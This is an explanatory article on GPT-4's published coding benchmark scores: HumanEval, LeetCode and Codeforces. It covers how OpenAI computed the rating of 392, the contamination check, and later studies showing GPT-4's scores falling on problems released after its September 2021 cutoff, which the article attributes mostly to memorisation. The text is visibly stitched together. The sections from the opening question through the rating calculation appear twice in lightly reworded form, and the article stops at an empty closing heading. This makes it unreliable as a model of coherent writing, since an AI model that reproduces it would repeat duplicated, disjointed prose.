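# GPT-4's coding scores: results on unseen problems, and one attempt versus many

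## What did OpenAI report about GPT-4's coding, and how were the scores produced?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and published its scores on three programming tests, along with results on bar exams and school tests. Outside testers soon found that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. This raised the suspicion that the model had recalled old answers, and the question of whether OpenAI's scores overstated its programming ability.

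GPT-4's successors have scored much higher. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a Codeforces rating of 2,724 for o3. GPT-4's rating was 392, but OpenAI computed the two ratings by different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. The same suspicion can still arise for any model whose training data include much of the public internet.

### How a coding test works

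A tester gives the model a problem statement, runs the program the model writes on a set of inputs, and checks the outputs. Contest problem statements usually include a few example tests, which are pairs of input and output that the solver can use. Hidden tests decide whether the program is correct, and on Codeforces a program has to pass all of them.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argue for running generated code rather than comparing it with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. When they scored programs by BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, correct and incorrect programs often got similar scores. Running the code, however, is only as reliable as the tests. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, point out that a program can pass every test in CodeContests, an older public collection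 of contest problems, and still give a wrong answer (about 4% of the time) or run too slowly (about 42%).

A tester can also let the model try more than once. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of ten programs passes, the score will usually be higher than with a single try. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its attempt budget, which is the number of programs, model calls or tokens the tester allows per problem. The first-attempt score is the share of problems the model is expected to solve with one generated program each.

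The age of the problems matters too. A model's training cutoff is the date after which almost nothing entered its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's cutoff as September 2021, and a footnote mentions a small amount of later material. An unseen problem is one published after the cutoff or kept private, so the model cannot have trained on it. Contamination is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close copies in the training data. It may do no harm, because a model does not retain everything in its training data. It does harm when it leads to memorisation, where the model solves a problem by recalling all or part of a stored solution instead of working it out.

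### HumanEval, LeetCode and Codeforces

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, wrote for their 2021 paper. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Problems have an average of 7.7 tests each. Some are trivial. One asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and Codex, the model in that paper, got it right 90% of the time. Codex succeeded 17% of the time on a problem that asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% of the time on one that asks for a function that undoes a simple letter-shuffling code.

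Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand so that Codex would not have seen them in training. Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the site where programmers share code, which already held solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten public collections of Codeforces solutions. But the team put HumanEval on GitHub in the summer of 2021, shortly before GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4 may have seen the problems in training.

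LeetCode is a website where people practise for job interviews at software companies. Its problems are longer than HumanEval's and are labelled easy, medium or hard.

Codeforces holds live, timed contests whose problems often require an algorithm that is fast enough as well as correct. The contests are divided by difficulty, from Division 1 (hardest) to Division 4 (easiest). Entrants earn a rating based on how they place against each other, so the Codeforces result needs more explanation than a percentage of problems solved.

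### The scores of March 2023

OpenAI gave these figures for GPT-4 and for its predecessor GPT-3.5:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| LeetCode, easy | 31 of 41 (76%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| LeetCode, medium | 21 of 80 (26%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| LeetCode, hard | 3 of 45 (7%) | 0 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th percentile) | 260 (below 5th percentile) |

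The HumanEval result was a large step up from Codex, which had solved 28.8% of the problems with a single sample each less than two years before. The Codeforces result was poor, among the worst in a long table of exams where GPT-4 often placed above most human candidates. OpenAI therefore disclosed that GPT-4 was weak at contest programming, but a reader who saw only the HumanEval figure could easily have missed it.

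The rows cover two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI ran HumanEval on the base model, which had completed only its main training. It ran the exams, including LeetCode and Codeforces, on the finished model, which had also been trained to follow instructions through reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two versions on multiple-choice exams (averages of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the finished model), but it published no such comparison for code.

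OpenAI labels the HumanEval result "0-shot" in its table, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples. The label does not refer to the number of attempts allowed per problem, which is not in the table. The reported 67.0% does not match a single pass through the 164 problems, since solving 109 would give 66.5% and solving 110 would give 67.1%. It may be an average over several programs per problem, which is a normal way to estimate a first-attempt score.

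OpenAI's appendix on exam methods has a section about Codeforces but none about LeetCode. It doesn't specify when the 166 LeetCode problems were released, how many attempts GPT-4 had at each, or whether the model received any test results between attempts.

### How OpenAI arrived at 392

The procedure for Codeforces, as OpenAI describes it, went like this:

1. OpenAI took 10 recent contests of roughly 6 problems each, so about 60 problems.
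2. It gave the model 10 attempts at each problem.
3. From the model's performance in a contest it adjusted the rating again and again, as if the model had entered that same contest many times with the same result, until the rating stopped moving.
4. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the final ratings over all the contests.

To see what step 3 does, one needs to know how the rating works. The founder of Codeforces, who posts there as MikeMirzayanov, described it as very close to Elo, the system known from chess. If two entrants have ratings a and b, the chance that the first finishes above the second is

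1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so that a lead of 400 points makes the odds ten to one. From these chances the site works out the place that each entrant should expect. Entrants who finish higher than expected gain points and those who finish lower lose them. The rating comes to rest when the expected place and the actual place agree.

Quan and colleagues solve for that resting point directly. Suppose a model competes against 1,000 people, all rated 1,200. Under their equation, its rating is 818 if it comes 900th, 402 if it comes 990th, and about 0 if it comes 999th. Below that, the equation has no solution and the rating would keep falling, because no rating is low enough to make last place the expected result.

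This matters because GPT-4 was so often at the very bottom. OpenAI writes that in roughly half of the simulations the model solved no problem at all, and that each of these gave a rating of 0. It does not explain where the 0 comes from. Presumably it is a floor in the calculation, since the rating of a model in last place would otherwise sink without end. The published figure is then an average of many zeros and some much higher values:

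0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × x = 392, which gives x = 784.

In the runs where GPT-4 solved at least one problem, its rating averaged about 800. This is an estimate because OpenAI says only that about half of the runs solved nothing, and it gives one figure for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The average would be 713 if GPT-4 solved nothing in 45% of its runs, and 871 if it solved nothing in 55%. GPT-4's highest rating in a single contest was around 1,300, compared with around 1,000 for GPT-3.5.

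The average also depends on the floor, which has little to do with programming. Quan and colleagues reported that the lowest percentile of human ratings on Codeforces was 348 in November 2024. If OpenAI had used that as its floor, GPT-4 would have scored about 566 or slightly more with the same programs and verdicts. I wouldn't call 566 more accurate, but the rating is a poor basis for fine comparisons if an arbitrary setting can change it by 170 points.

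## What did OpenAI report about GPT-4's coding, and how were the scores produced?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and published its scores on three programming tests, along with results on bar exams and school tests. Outside testers soon found that it solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, but none out of ten recent ones. This raised the suspicion that the model had recalled old answers, in which case OpenAI's scores may have overstated its programming ability.

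GPT-4 is now a historical model, and its successors score much higher. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the later o3 model a Codeforces rating of 2,724. GPT-4's rating was 392, but OpenAI computed the two by different methods, so the comparison is rough. The same suspicion can still arise for any model whose training data include much of the public internet.

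### How a coding test works

A tester gives the model a problem statement, runs the program it writes on a set of inputs, and checks the outputs. Contest problem statements usually include a few example tests, which are pairs of input and output that the solver can use. Whether the program is correct is judged on other tests, which are hidden from the solver. On Codeforces, a program has to pass all the hidden tests.

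Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argue for running generated code rather than comparing it with a reference solution. Many different programs can do the same job, so similarity to a reference proves little. When the researchers scored programs by BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, correct and incorrect programs often got similar scores. But running the code is only as reliable as the tests. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, point out that a program can pass every test in CodeContests, an older public collection of contest problems, and still give a wrong answer (about 4% of the time) or run too slowly (about 42%).

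A tester can also let the model try more than once. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of ten programs passes, the score will usually be higher than with a single try. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its attempt budget, which is the number of programs, model calls or tokens the tester allows per problem. The first-attempt score is the expected share of problems solved when the model generates one program for each.

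The age of the problems also matters. A model's training cutoff is the date after which almost nothing entered its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's cutoff as September 2021 and notes a small amount of later material in a footnote. An unseen problem is one that its writers published after the cutoff or kept private, so the model cannot have trained on it. Contamination means that the training data contains test problems, their solutions or close copies. It may do no harm, because a model does not retain everything in its training data. The harm comes from memorisation, where the model recalls all or part of a stored solution instead of working the problem out.

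### HumanEval, LeetCode and Codeforces

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote for their 2021 paper. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Some are trivial, such as adding 1 to every number in a list, which Codex, the model in that paper, got right 90% of the time. Codex succeeded 17% of the time at summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% of the time at undoing a simple letter-shuffling code.

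Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to keep them out of Codex's training data. Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten public collections of Codeforces solutions. But the team put HumanEval itself on GitHub in the summer of 2021, shortly before GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4's training data may have included the problems.

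LeetCode is a website where people practise for job interviews at software companies. Its problems carry the labels easy, medium and hard.

Codeforces holds live, timed contests that often require an algorithm that is fast enough as well as correct. The contests are divided by difficulty, from Division 1 (hardest) to Division 4 (easiest). Entrants earn a rating based on how they place against each other, so the Codeforces result needs more explanation than a share of problems solved.

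### The scores of March 2023

OpenAI gave these figures for GPT-4 and for its predecessor GPT-3.5:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% |
| LeetCode, easy | 31 of 41 (76%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| LeetCode, medium | 21 of 80 (26%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| LeetCode, hard | 3 of 45 (7%) | 0 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 392 (below 5th percentile) | 260 (below 5th percentile) |

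The HumanEval result was a large improvement on Codex, which had solved 28.8% of the problems with a single sample less than two years earlier. The Codeforces result looked very poor, and it appeared in a long table of exams where GPT-4 often placed above most human candidates. So OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was weak at contest programming, though a reader who saw only the HumanEval figure could easily have missed it.

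The rows cover two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI ran HumanEval on the base model, which had completed only its main training, and ran the exams, including LeetCode and Codeforces, on the finished model. The finished model had also been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model better at following instructions. In OpenAI's tests, the two versions scored almost the same on multiple-choice exams (averaging 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the finished one), but that comparison did not include code.

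OpenAI's table marks GPT-4's 67.0% on HumanEval as "0-shot", which means the prompt contained no worked examples. The label does not refer to the number of attempts per problem, which the table doesn't state. The score doesn't match a single pass through the test's 164 problems, since solving 109 would give 66.5% and solving 110 would give 67.1%. It may instead be an average over several programs per problem, which is a normal way to estimate a first-attempt score.

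OpenAI's appendix on exam methods has a section about Codeforces but none about LeetCode. It doesn't specify when the 166 LeetCode problems came out, how many attempts GPT-4 had at each, or whether the model got any test results between attempts.

### How OpenAI arrived at 392

The procedure for Codeforces, as OpenAI describes it, went like this:

1. OpenAI took 10 recent contests of roughly 6 problems each, so about 60 problems.
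2. It gave the model 10 attempts at each problem.
3. From the model's performance in a contest it adjusted the rating again and again, as if the model had entered that same contest many times with the same result, until the rating stopped moving.
4. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the final ratings over all the contests.

To see what step 3 does, one needs to know how the rating works. The founder of Codeforces, who posts there as MikeMirzayanov, described it as very close to Elo, the system known from chess. If two entrants have ratings a and b, the chance that the first finishes above the second is

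1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so that a lead of 400 points makes the odds ten to one. From these chances the site works out the place that each entrant should expect. Entrants who finish higher than expected gain points and those who finish lower lose them. The rating comes to rest when the expected place and the actual place agree.

Quan and colleagues solve directly for the rating at which a model would settle. For example, suppose a model competes against 1,000 people who are all rated 1,200. Their equation gives it a rating of 818 if it finishes 900th, 402 if it finishes 990th, and about 0 if it finishes 999th. The equation has no solution for last place, because no rating is low enough to make last place the expected result, so the rating would keep falling.

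This matters because GPT-4 was so often at the very bottom. OpenAI writes that in roughly half of the simulations the model solved no problem at all, and that each of these gave a rating of 0. It does not explain where the 0 comes from. Presumably it is a floor in the calculation, since the rating of a model in last place would otherwise sink without end. The published figure is then an average of many zeros and some much higher values:

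0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × x = 392, which gives x = 784.

In runs where GPT-4 solved at least one problem, its rating averaged roughly 800. This is an estimate because OpenAI reports only that about half of runs solved nothing, without separating GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. The average would be 713 if GPT-4 solved nothing in 45% of its runs, and 871 if it solved nothing in 55%. Its highest rating on a single contest was around 1,300, compared with around 1,000 for GPT-3.5.

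The average also depends on the floor, an arbitrary setting that has little to do with programming. Quan and colleagues found that the lowest percentile of human ratings on Codeforces was 348 in November 2024. If OpenAI had used 348 as its floor, GPT-4 would have scored about 566 or slightly more with the same programs and verdicts. There is no reason to consider 566 more accurate, but the score is a poor basis for fine comparisons because changing the floor can move it by 170 points.

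A person doesn't reach a rating of 392 the way GPT-4 did, by failing completely half of the time and doing modestly otherwise. A person carries one rating from contest to contest, and a bad day lowers it without resetting it to 0. A displayed rating can also understate a newcomer's working rating. Under the rules that MikeMirzayanov later announced for new accounts, the site displays a rating of 0 at first but calculates with 1,400, and it closes the gap with bonus points over the first six rounds (500 after the first, then 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50). Someone whose profile shows 392 after a single contest has lost 108 points in it and has a working rating of 1,292. This person may be a decent programmer who has hardly competed yet.

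The percentile is uncertain for a similar reason. Quan and colleagues' table puts a rating of 392 at about the 11th percentile, while OpenAI reported "below 5th". The dates differ, and perhaps the populations do too, but the main problem is that the lowest ratings are close together, with only 35 points between the 1st and 10th percentiles.

The choice of contests adds further uncertainty, and OpenAI did not name the ones it used. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings varied from one contest to the next with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, and they used 54 contests to reduce the uncertainty of the average to about 50 points. With ten contests, the same spread would leave an uncertainty of roughly 95 to 160 points. OpenAI's 100 simulations per contest even out the luck in the model's attempts, but not the effect of which contests were chosen. Ratings can also vary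 widely between runs of the same contest, even for much newer models. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *When Elo Lies* that DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem of a Division 1 contest in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points.

OpenAI changed its method for its 2025 paper. It still allowed ten submissions per problem, but it fitted a single rating to the model's places in all the contests, so a contest in which the model solved nothing no longer counted as a zero in an average. It also ran the full set of tests for each problem and checked its grading against the site's own. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, got a rating of 808. That is close to the 784 above, but the models, contests and calculations all differ, so the similarity may well be chance.

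### The check for contamination

OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for test problems. It first removed everything except letters and digits from both the test items and the training text. It then took three random 50-character stretches from each test item, or the whole item if it was shorter. If any of these appeared in the training text, OpenAI counted the item as contaminated, and it recomputed the score without the contaminated items.

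The contamination check found nothing for Codeforces or any of the three levels of LeetCode. It flagged 25% of the HumanEval problems. Excluding them lowered the score from 67.0% to 65.58%, which implies that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems. This suggests that contamination made little difference to the overall HumanEval score.

The check is good at finding exact copies but much worse at finding altered ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a copy differs from the original in one character out of twenty, scattered at random, a given stretch of 50 characters has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of surviving intact, and the chance that at least one of three survives is only about 21%. Real differences are often this small. For example, one website may print a limit with the sign "≤" and another with the typesetting command "\le". Stripping out the symbols removes the first entirely but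 leaves the letters "le" from the second. In their essay *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the method brittle because it would miss a problem whose names and numbers had been changed. They recommend comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, because a paraphrase has an embedding close to that of its original. OpenAI used this sort of embedding search for its 2025 paper.

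A more serious gap, at least for code, is that OpenAI searched for the questions but not the answers. A file on GitHub may contain a working solution labeled only with the contest number, and the model could learn from it without the check finding a match. OpenAI also did not search the data from the later training stage, reasoning that this set was far smaller and unlikely to contain any particular question. A result of 0% therefore means that OpenAI found no verbatim problem statements, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 had never trained on the problems.

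### What "overstated" could mean

The complaint that OpenAI overstated GPT-4's coding ability combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the published scores were too high, so that GPT-4 would have scored below 67.0% on new problems like HumanEval's, for example, or solved fewer than 31 of 41 easy LeetCode problems if it had seen none of them before. The second is that people inferred too much from GPT-4's success on old problems when they took a correct answer to a well-known exercise as a sign that the model could solve new ones like it.

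The ten old Codeforces problems that GPT-4 solved bear mostly on the latter claim, because they were never part of OpenAI's score. Narayanan and Kapoor, who drew wide attention to the result, acknowledge that OpenAI used recent contests for its rating and that GPT-4 did very badly on them. Memorisation could have misled a great many users even if the rating of 392 was, if anything, too low. HumanEval and LeetCode are harder to settle, because HumanEval's problems were public before the cutoff and OpenAI gave no dates for the LeetCode problems.

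## How far did GPT-4's score fall on problems newer than its training data?

A tester who knows when each problem was published can check for a fall in score without access to the model's training data. Codeforces and LeetCode suit this check because both added problems steadily for years before and after GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff. Codeforces also publishes contestants' solutions after each contest, so a model trained on web pages may learn the answers to old problems as well as the problems.

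Several groups tested GPT-4 on problems newer than its training data, and all found that its score fell, though the size of the drop varied a lot. On easy problems, its first-attempt score dropped by about 70 percentage points in a large Codeforces test and by about 23 points in a large LeetCode test.

### The first checks

Horace He, who had earlier helped build a collection of coding problems called APPS, tested GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved ten from before 2021 and failed ten recent ones. He posted the result on Twitter in March 2023 and took it as strong evidence of contamination.

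GPT-4 solved ten of the twenty problems, and those ten were exactly the old ones. Although the sample is small, this is very unlikely to be luck. If a problem's age had made no difference, all 184,756 possible sets of ten would have been equally likely, and only one of them contains all ten old problems.

The zero on its own is much less informative. If GPT-4's true success rate on recent easy problems is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. That chance falls to 5% when

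p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259.

At the usual one-sided 95% level, 0 out of 10 on new problems is compatible with any true success rate up to about 26%. In a later and much larger test, the rate on easy problems was 11.7%. A model with that rate would fail ten times in a row 29% of the time (0.883^10), so Horace He's result doesn't show that GPT-4 was unable to solve new problems. By the same reasoning, ten out of ten on older ones is compatible with any true rate above 74%. Together, the two bounds imply a fall of at least 48 points, with about 90% confidence.

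It also doesn't show when the drop occurred, since "before 2021" and "recent" are far apart. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the gap by testing GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved problems from before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. They give no counts, so error bars can't be calculated. Still, the change came within about a week, in the month that OpenAI gives as the training cutoff.

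Narayanan and Kapoor also gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, and its reply included a link to the exact contest where the problem had appeared, along with a round number that was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have retained the link from its training data. They call this definitive proof that GPT-4 had memorised problems in its training set. It does prove that the model had stored details about a particular problem. This makes it more plausible that GPT-4 also recalled solutions, but doesn't show that it did, because it could have retained where a problem appeared without retaining the solution.

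### A larger test on Codeforces

In December 2023 a team of researchers published a test on 4,957 Codeforces problems, which they sorted into three bands of difficulty. They used gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, and gave it no worked examples. With a single program per problem (the team also tried five), the results were:

| Difficulty | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Fall in points |
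|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81.4% | 11.7% | 69.7 |
| Medium | 43.7% | 0% | 43.7 |
| Hard | 11.4% | 0% | 11.4 |

The results on easy problems are consistent with Horace He's result from March. A model with a true success rate of 81.4% would solve ten out of ten problems about 13% of the time, so his sample slightly exaggerated both GPT-4's success on old problems and its failure on new ones, but it was not a wildly unlikely result. The results on medium problems are new information and arguably worse for GPT-4, which solved more than four in ten of the old problems but none of the new ones. A score of zero doesn't rule out a small amount of skill, since even 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

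To see when the score fell, the researchers computed the share of problems solved within a window of release dates, then slid the window forward in time. Each Codeforces contest has only a handful of problems, so without this averaging the curve would be too erratic to read. But the averaging also blurs sudden changes. If the true rate on easy problems fell from 81.4% to 11.7% overnight, a window with half its problems on each side of that night would show about 47%, wrongly suggesting a gradual decline. The researchers still saw an abrupt drop after September 2021, at every level of difficulty and for every type of problem. Narayanan and Kapoor had dated the change more precisely, but only for easy problems.

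Most of GPT-4's errors were crude. About 70% were "wrong answer on test 1", the message Codeforces gives when a program runs but prints the wrong output on the first test. That test is normally the first example in the problem statement, which includes the correct output, so most of the failed programs gave a wrong answer to a case whose answer was in GPT-4's prompt. A program with a sound method that overlooks a rare case, or runs too slowly on large inputs, would usually pass test 1 and fail a later test.

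The researchers ran the same comparison on CodeLlama, from Meta, and DeepSeek-Coder, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their scores fell less than GPT-4's, but both models had trained on more recent data, so September 2021 was not the boundary between seen and unseen problems for them. Some of the difference may also be because a model that solves few of the old problems has fewer points to lose.

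Other groups found that GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems also changed at the training cutoff. In *Flows*, Josifoski, Klein and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for code directly, and its solve rate fell from around 80% on problems from before the cutoff to 23% on later ones. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version, gpt-4-0314, on 8,116 Codeforces problems. The model did better on problems with more mentions on GitHub, but only if the problems were older than the cutoff.

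Roberts and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 puzzles from after the cutoff, which puts its true rate below about 4%. But here it had to give the final answer without writing code. Most people would also fail at that, so this result is weak evidence about its programming ability.

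### LeetCode

Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the giant*, made a similar comparison on LeetCode with 723 problems. They pasted each problem by hand into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with GPT-4 as the underlying model, and submitted the resulting program to LeetCode, which ran it on the site's own tests. Each problem got one program, so these are first-attempt scores. The paper reports percentages by topic and difficulty, and working back from them gives these counts:

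| Difficulty | Before September 2021 | After September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59 of 67 (88%) | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| Medium | 171 of 241 (71%) | 42 of 133 (32%) |
| Hard | 76 of 161 (47%) | 6 of 92 (7%) |
| All | 306 of 469 (65%) | 67 of 254 (26%) |

Arefin and colleagues write that GPT-4 was about half as successful on the new problems as on the old ones, but by these counts the ratio is closer to 40%.

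A change in the mix of difficulties explains only between one and two points of the 39-point fall. The newer set had slightly more hard problems than the older one (36% against 34%). If GPT-4 had kept its new success rate at each difficulty level but faced the old mix, it would have solved 27.8% of the problems instead of 26.4%. This calculation relies on LeetCode's difficulty labels, so it would miss a change in how hard "medium" problems are.

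LeetCode also publishes the share of human submissions that pass for each problem. Averaged over the problems in the study, this was about 51% for the old set and 45% for the new one. GPT-4 scored well above the human rate on old problems and well below it on new ones. The human rate is only a rough comparison because it counts every submission, including repeated tries by the same person and solutions copied from the site's discussion pages.

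GPT-3.5, which had the same training cutoff, fell even more steeply in relative terms, from 53% to 13%. GPT-4 had a modest lead on the old problems (65% against 53%) but solved twice as many of the new ones. Comparing the two models on old problems alone would have understated the improvement.

Arefin and colleagues then tested for memorisation by removing the examples and the constraints (the stated limits on the size and range of the inputs) from 673 problems. On old problems, GPT-4 did about as well as it had with the full text. On new problems, both models solved between 10% and 19%, whereas GPT-4 had solved 26% with the full text. The result on old problems looks like memorisation, because a model that recognises a problem has less need of the missing details. GPT-4 can't have memorised problems it never saw, so its successes on new ones show that it could sometimes infer the missing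 details. Arefin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 probably relied on both memorisation and inference.

They also checked what share of LeetCode's tests each wrong program passed. Among programs for new algorithm problems that ran without crashing but gave wrong answers, 65% passed no more than a fifth of the tests and 3% passed more than nine tenths. For old algorithm problems, the figures were 64% and 13%. Near misses were therefore rare on new problems, as in the Codeforces test, and somewhat more common on old ones, but the numbers are small: about 7 of 55 programs for old problems and 3 of 103 for new ones.

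*Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (Hou and Ji, 2024) used a smaller set of LeetCode problems, 100 from 25 contests, but allowed more attempts, up to five per problem. GPT-4 solved all 16 problems from the four contests older than its training cutoff. On the newer problems, when the researchers simply repeated the prompt, it solved 86% of the easy ones, 58% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones.

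GPT-4's score clearly fell on hard problems. On easy problems the fall may be small or absent, because only a few of the 16 old problems can have been easy, and a model with a true success rate of 86% will often get a few in a row right. When GPT-4 was given error messages and a tool for running its code, it solved every easy new problem within five attempts, so there was no fall at that level.

Hou and Ji saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5, which solved every old problem but did clearly worse on newer ones. They saw no significant drop in the other models they tested, which included Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They warn against reading much into this, because the companies had not stated clear training cutoffs for these models and some of the models could search the internet. Problems that were new to GPT-4 may therefore not have been new to them.

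### Why the falls differ in size

GPT-4 solved 81% of old easy problems on Codeforces and 88% on LeetCode. On new easy problems, it solved 12% on Codeforces and 66% on LeetCode. Nearly all of the difference between the two large tests' results on easy problems therefore comes from the new problems, most likely because the sites offer different kinds of problem.

An easy LeetCode problem usually tests a standard technique, which its wording tends to suggest. An easy Codeforces problem often needs only a few lines of code, but the solver first has to notice a fact about the puzzle that makes those lines sufficient. Codeforces problem-setters also write for a particular contest and try to avoid repeating old problems, whereas LeetCode takes many of its problems from job interviews, and users discuss interview questions online before the site adopts them. A LeetCode problem dated 2022 may therefore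 have been circulating in nearly the same words before September 2021. To the extent that this happened, the LeetCode tests understate how far GPT-4's score fell on unseen problems.

Hou and Ji quote an earlier test in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested a pre-release version of GPT-4 on 100 LeetCode problems from after October 2022. It solved 68% of the easy problems, 40% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones at the first attempt. Arefin and colleagues' LeetCode figures of 66%, 32% and 7% are close to these, given the small samples.

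The size of the reported fall also depends heavily on the difficulty of the problems chosen. On Codeforces, success would fall from 81% to 12% in a test of only easy problems, from about 46% to 4% in an equal mix of the three difficulty bands, and from 11% to 0% in a test of only hard problems. As the problems get harder, the fall shrinks from 70 to 42 to 11 points, but the share of GPT-4's earlier success that disappears grows from 86% to 91% to 100%. The fall is therefore largest on easy problems by the first measure and on hard problems by the second, so it is safer to give both success rates than the difference alone.

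On LeetCode, GPT-4 lost 26% of its earlier success rate on easy problems, 55% on medium ones and 86% on hard ones. The loss on hard LeetCode problems was about the same as the loss on easy Codeforces problems. The close match is probably a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to compare "easy" on one site with "easy" on the other.

The tests also didn't all use the same version of GPT-4. Roberts and colleagues used the March 2023 version, the December 2023 Codeforces test used the June version, and Arefin and colleagues used whatever version ChatGPT was running at the time. OpenAI gave the same training-data cutoff for the March and June versions, but later training can change how well a model writes code or follows instructions. Because the testers also chose different problems and wrote different prompts, we can't isolate the effect of the version from their results. For example, when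 Josifoski and colleagues tested GPT-4 on its own on Codeforces problems, they found nearly the same success rate on old problems as the December test found in its easy band (around 80% and 81.4%), but about twice the success rate on new ones (23% and 11.7%). The version, the choice of problems or the prompt could each explain the difference.

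## Does the fall show memorisation, harder problems or weak skill?

The sudden fall in GPT-4's scores on problems published after September 2021 is mainly evidence of memorisation. Its low scores on the newer Codeforces problems are evidence of weak skill at contest programming. Newer problems may also have been somewhat harder, but that would not explain why different models' scores fall at different dates.

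### Four explanations and what each predicts

GPT-4 may have memorised full or partial solutions to the old problems but not to the new ones. Or it may have done better on the old problems because they resembled others in its training data, even where it had not memorised a solution.

Problems with the same rating may also have become harder. A problem's difficulty rating on Codeforces depends on how well contestants did on it. If contestants improve over the years, a problem rated 1,000 in 2023 is harder than one rated 1,000 in 2013. Finally, the tests may have changed, so that a program of the same quality would pass less often.

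| Explanation | When scores should fall | Models with different cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of particular solutions | Suddenly, at the training cutoff | Fall at different dates |
| Familiarity with similar problems | Gradually, as new problems move away from the old ones | Fall at different dates, but slowly |
| Harder problems | Whenever the problems became harder | Fall at the same date |
| Changed tests | Whenever the tests changed | Fall at the same date |

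GPT-4 does perform better on familiar tasks. The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds* describes an experiment in which researchers at MIT and Boston University slightly altered the rules of eleven standard tasks. GPT-4 did much worse on the altered versions, though often still better than chance.

Familiarity with similar problems doesn't explain a sudden fall in GPT-4's scores. Codeforces problem-setters were inventing new puzzles before September 2021 too, so a problem from that August was probably about as unlike its predecessors as one from October. The main difference for GPT-4 was that the August problem could itself be in the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the change came within about a week, which a slow rise in difficulty wouldn't easily explain either.

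### Why "memorisation or weak skill" is a false choice

Suppose GPT-4 can solve a share s of some kind of problem without recalling a solution, and recalls solutions to a share m of the rest. Its score on old problems is then

s + (1 − s)m

and its score on equally hard unseen problems is s. The difference, (1 − s)m, is the amount by which recall inflated the old score. The score after the fall, s, measures skill under the conditions of the test, which here means one program per problem.

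In the large Codeforces test by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), GPT-4 solved 81.4% of old easy problems and 11.7% of new ones. This gives m = 0.79, so GPT-4 would have recalled solutions to about four in five of the easy problems it could not otherwise solve. The same calculation on Arefin and colleagues' easy LeetCode problems gives m = 0.65, so recall may have worked nearly as often on LeetCode as on Codeforces. GPT-4's score fell much less on LeetCode because it could solve most of the easy problems there without recall.

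These figures assume that the old and new problems were equally hard. If GPT-4 could have solved 30% of the old easy Codeforces problems without recalling them, and the new ones were hard enough to cut that to 11.7%, recall would still account for 51 of the 70 points lost, and m would be 0.73. The rise in difficulty would have to be very large to explain most of the fall.

GPT-4 solved none of the new medium or hard Codeforces problems, so m equals its score on the old ones, which was 0.44 for medium and 0.11 for hard. It makes sense that GPT-4 would recall fewer solutions to hard problems, because the programs tend to be longer and fewer people solve the problems and post their code.

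### Did GPT-4 do better on widely copied problems?

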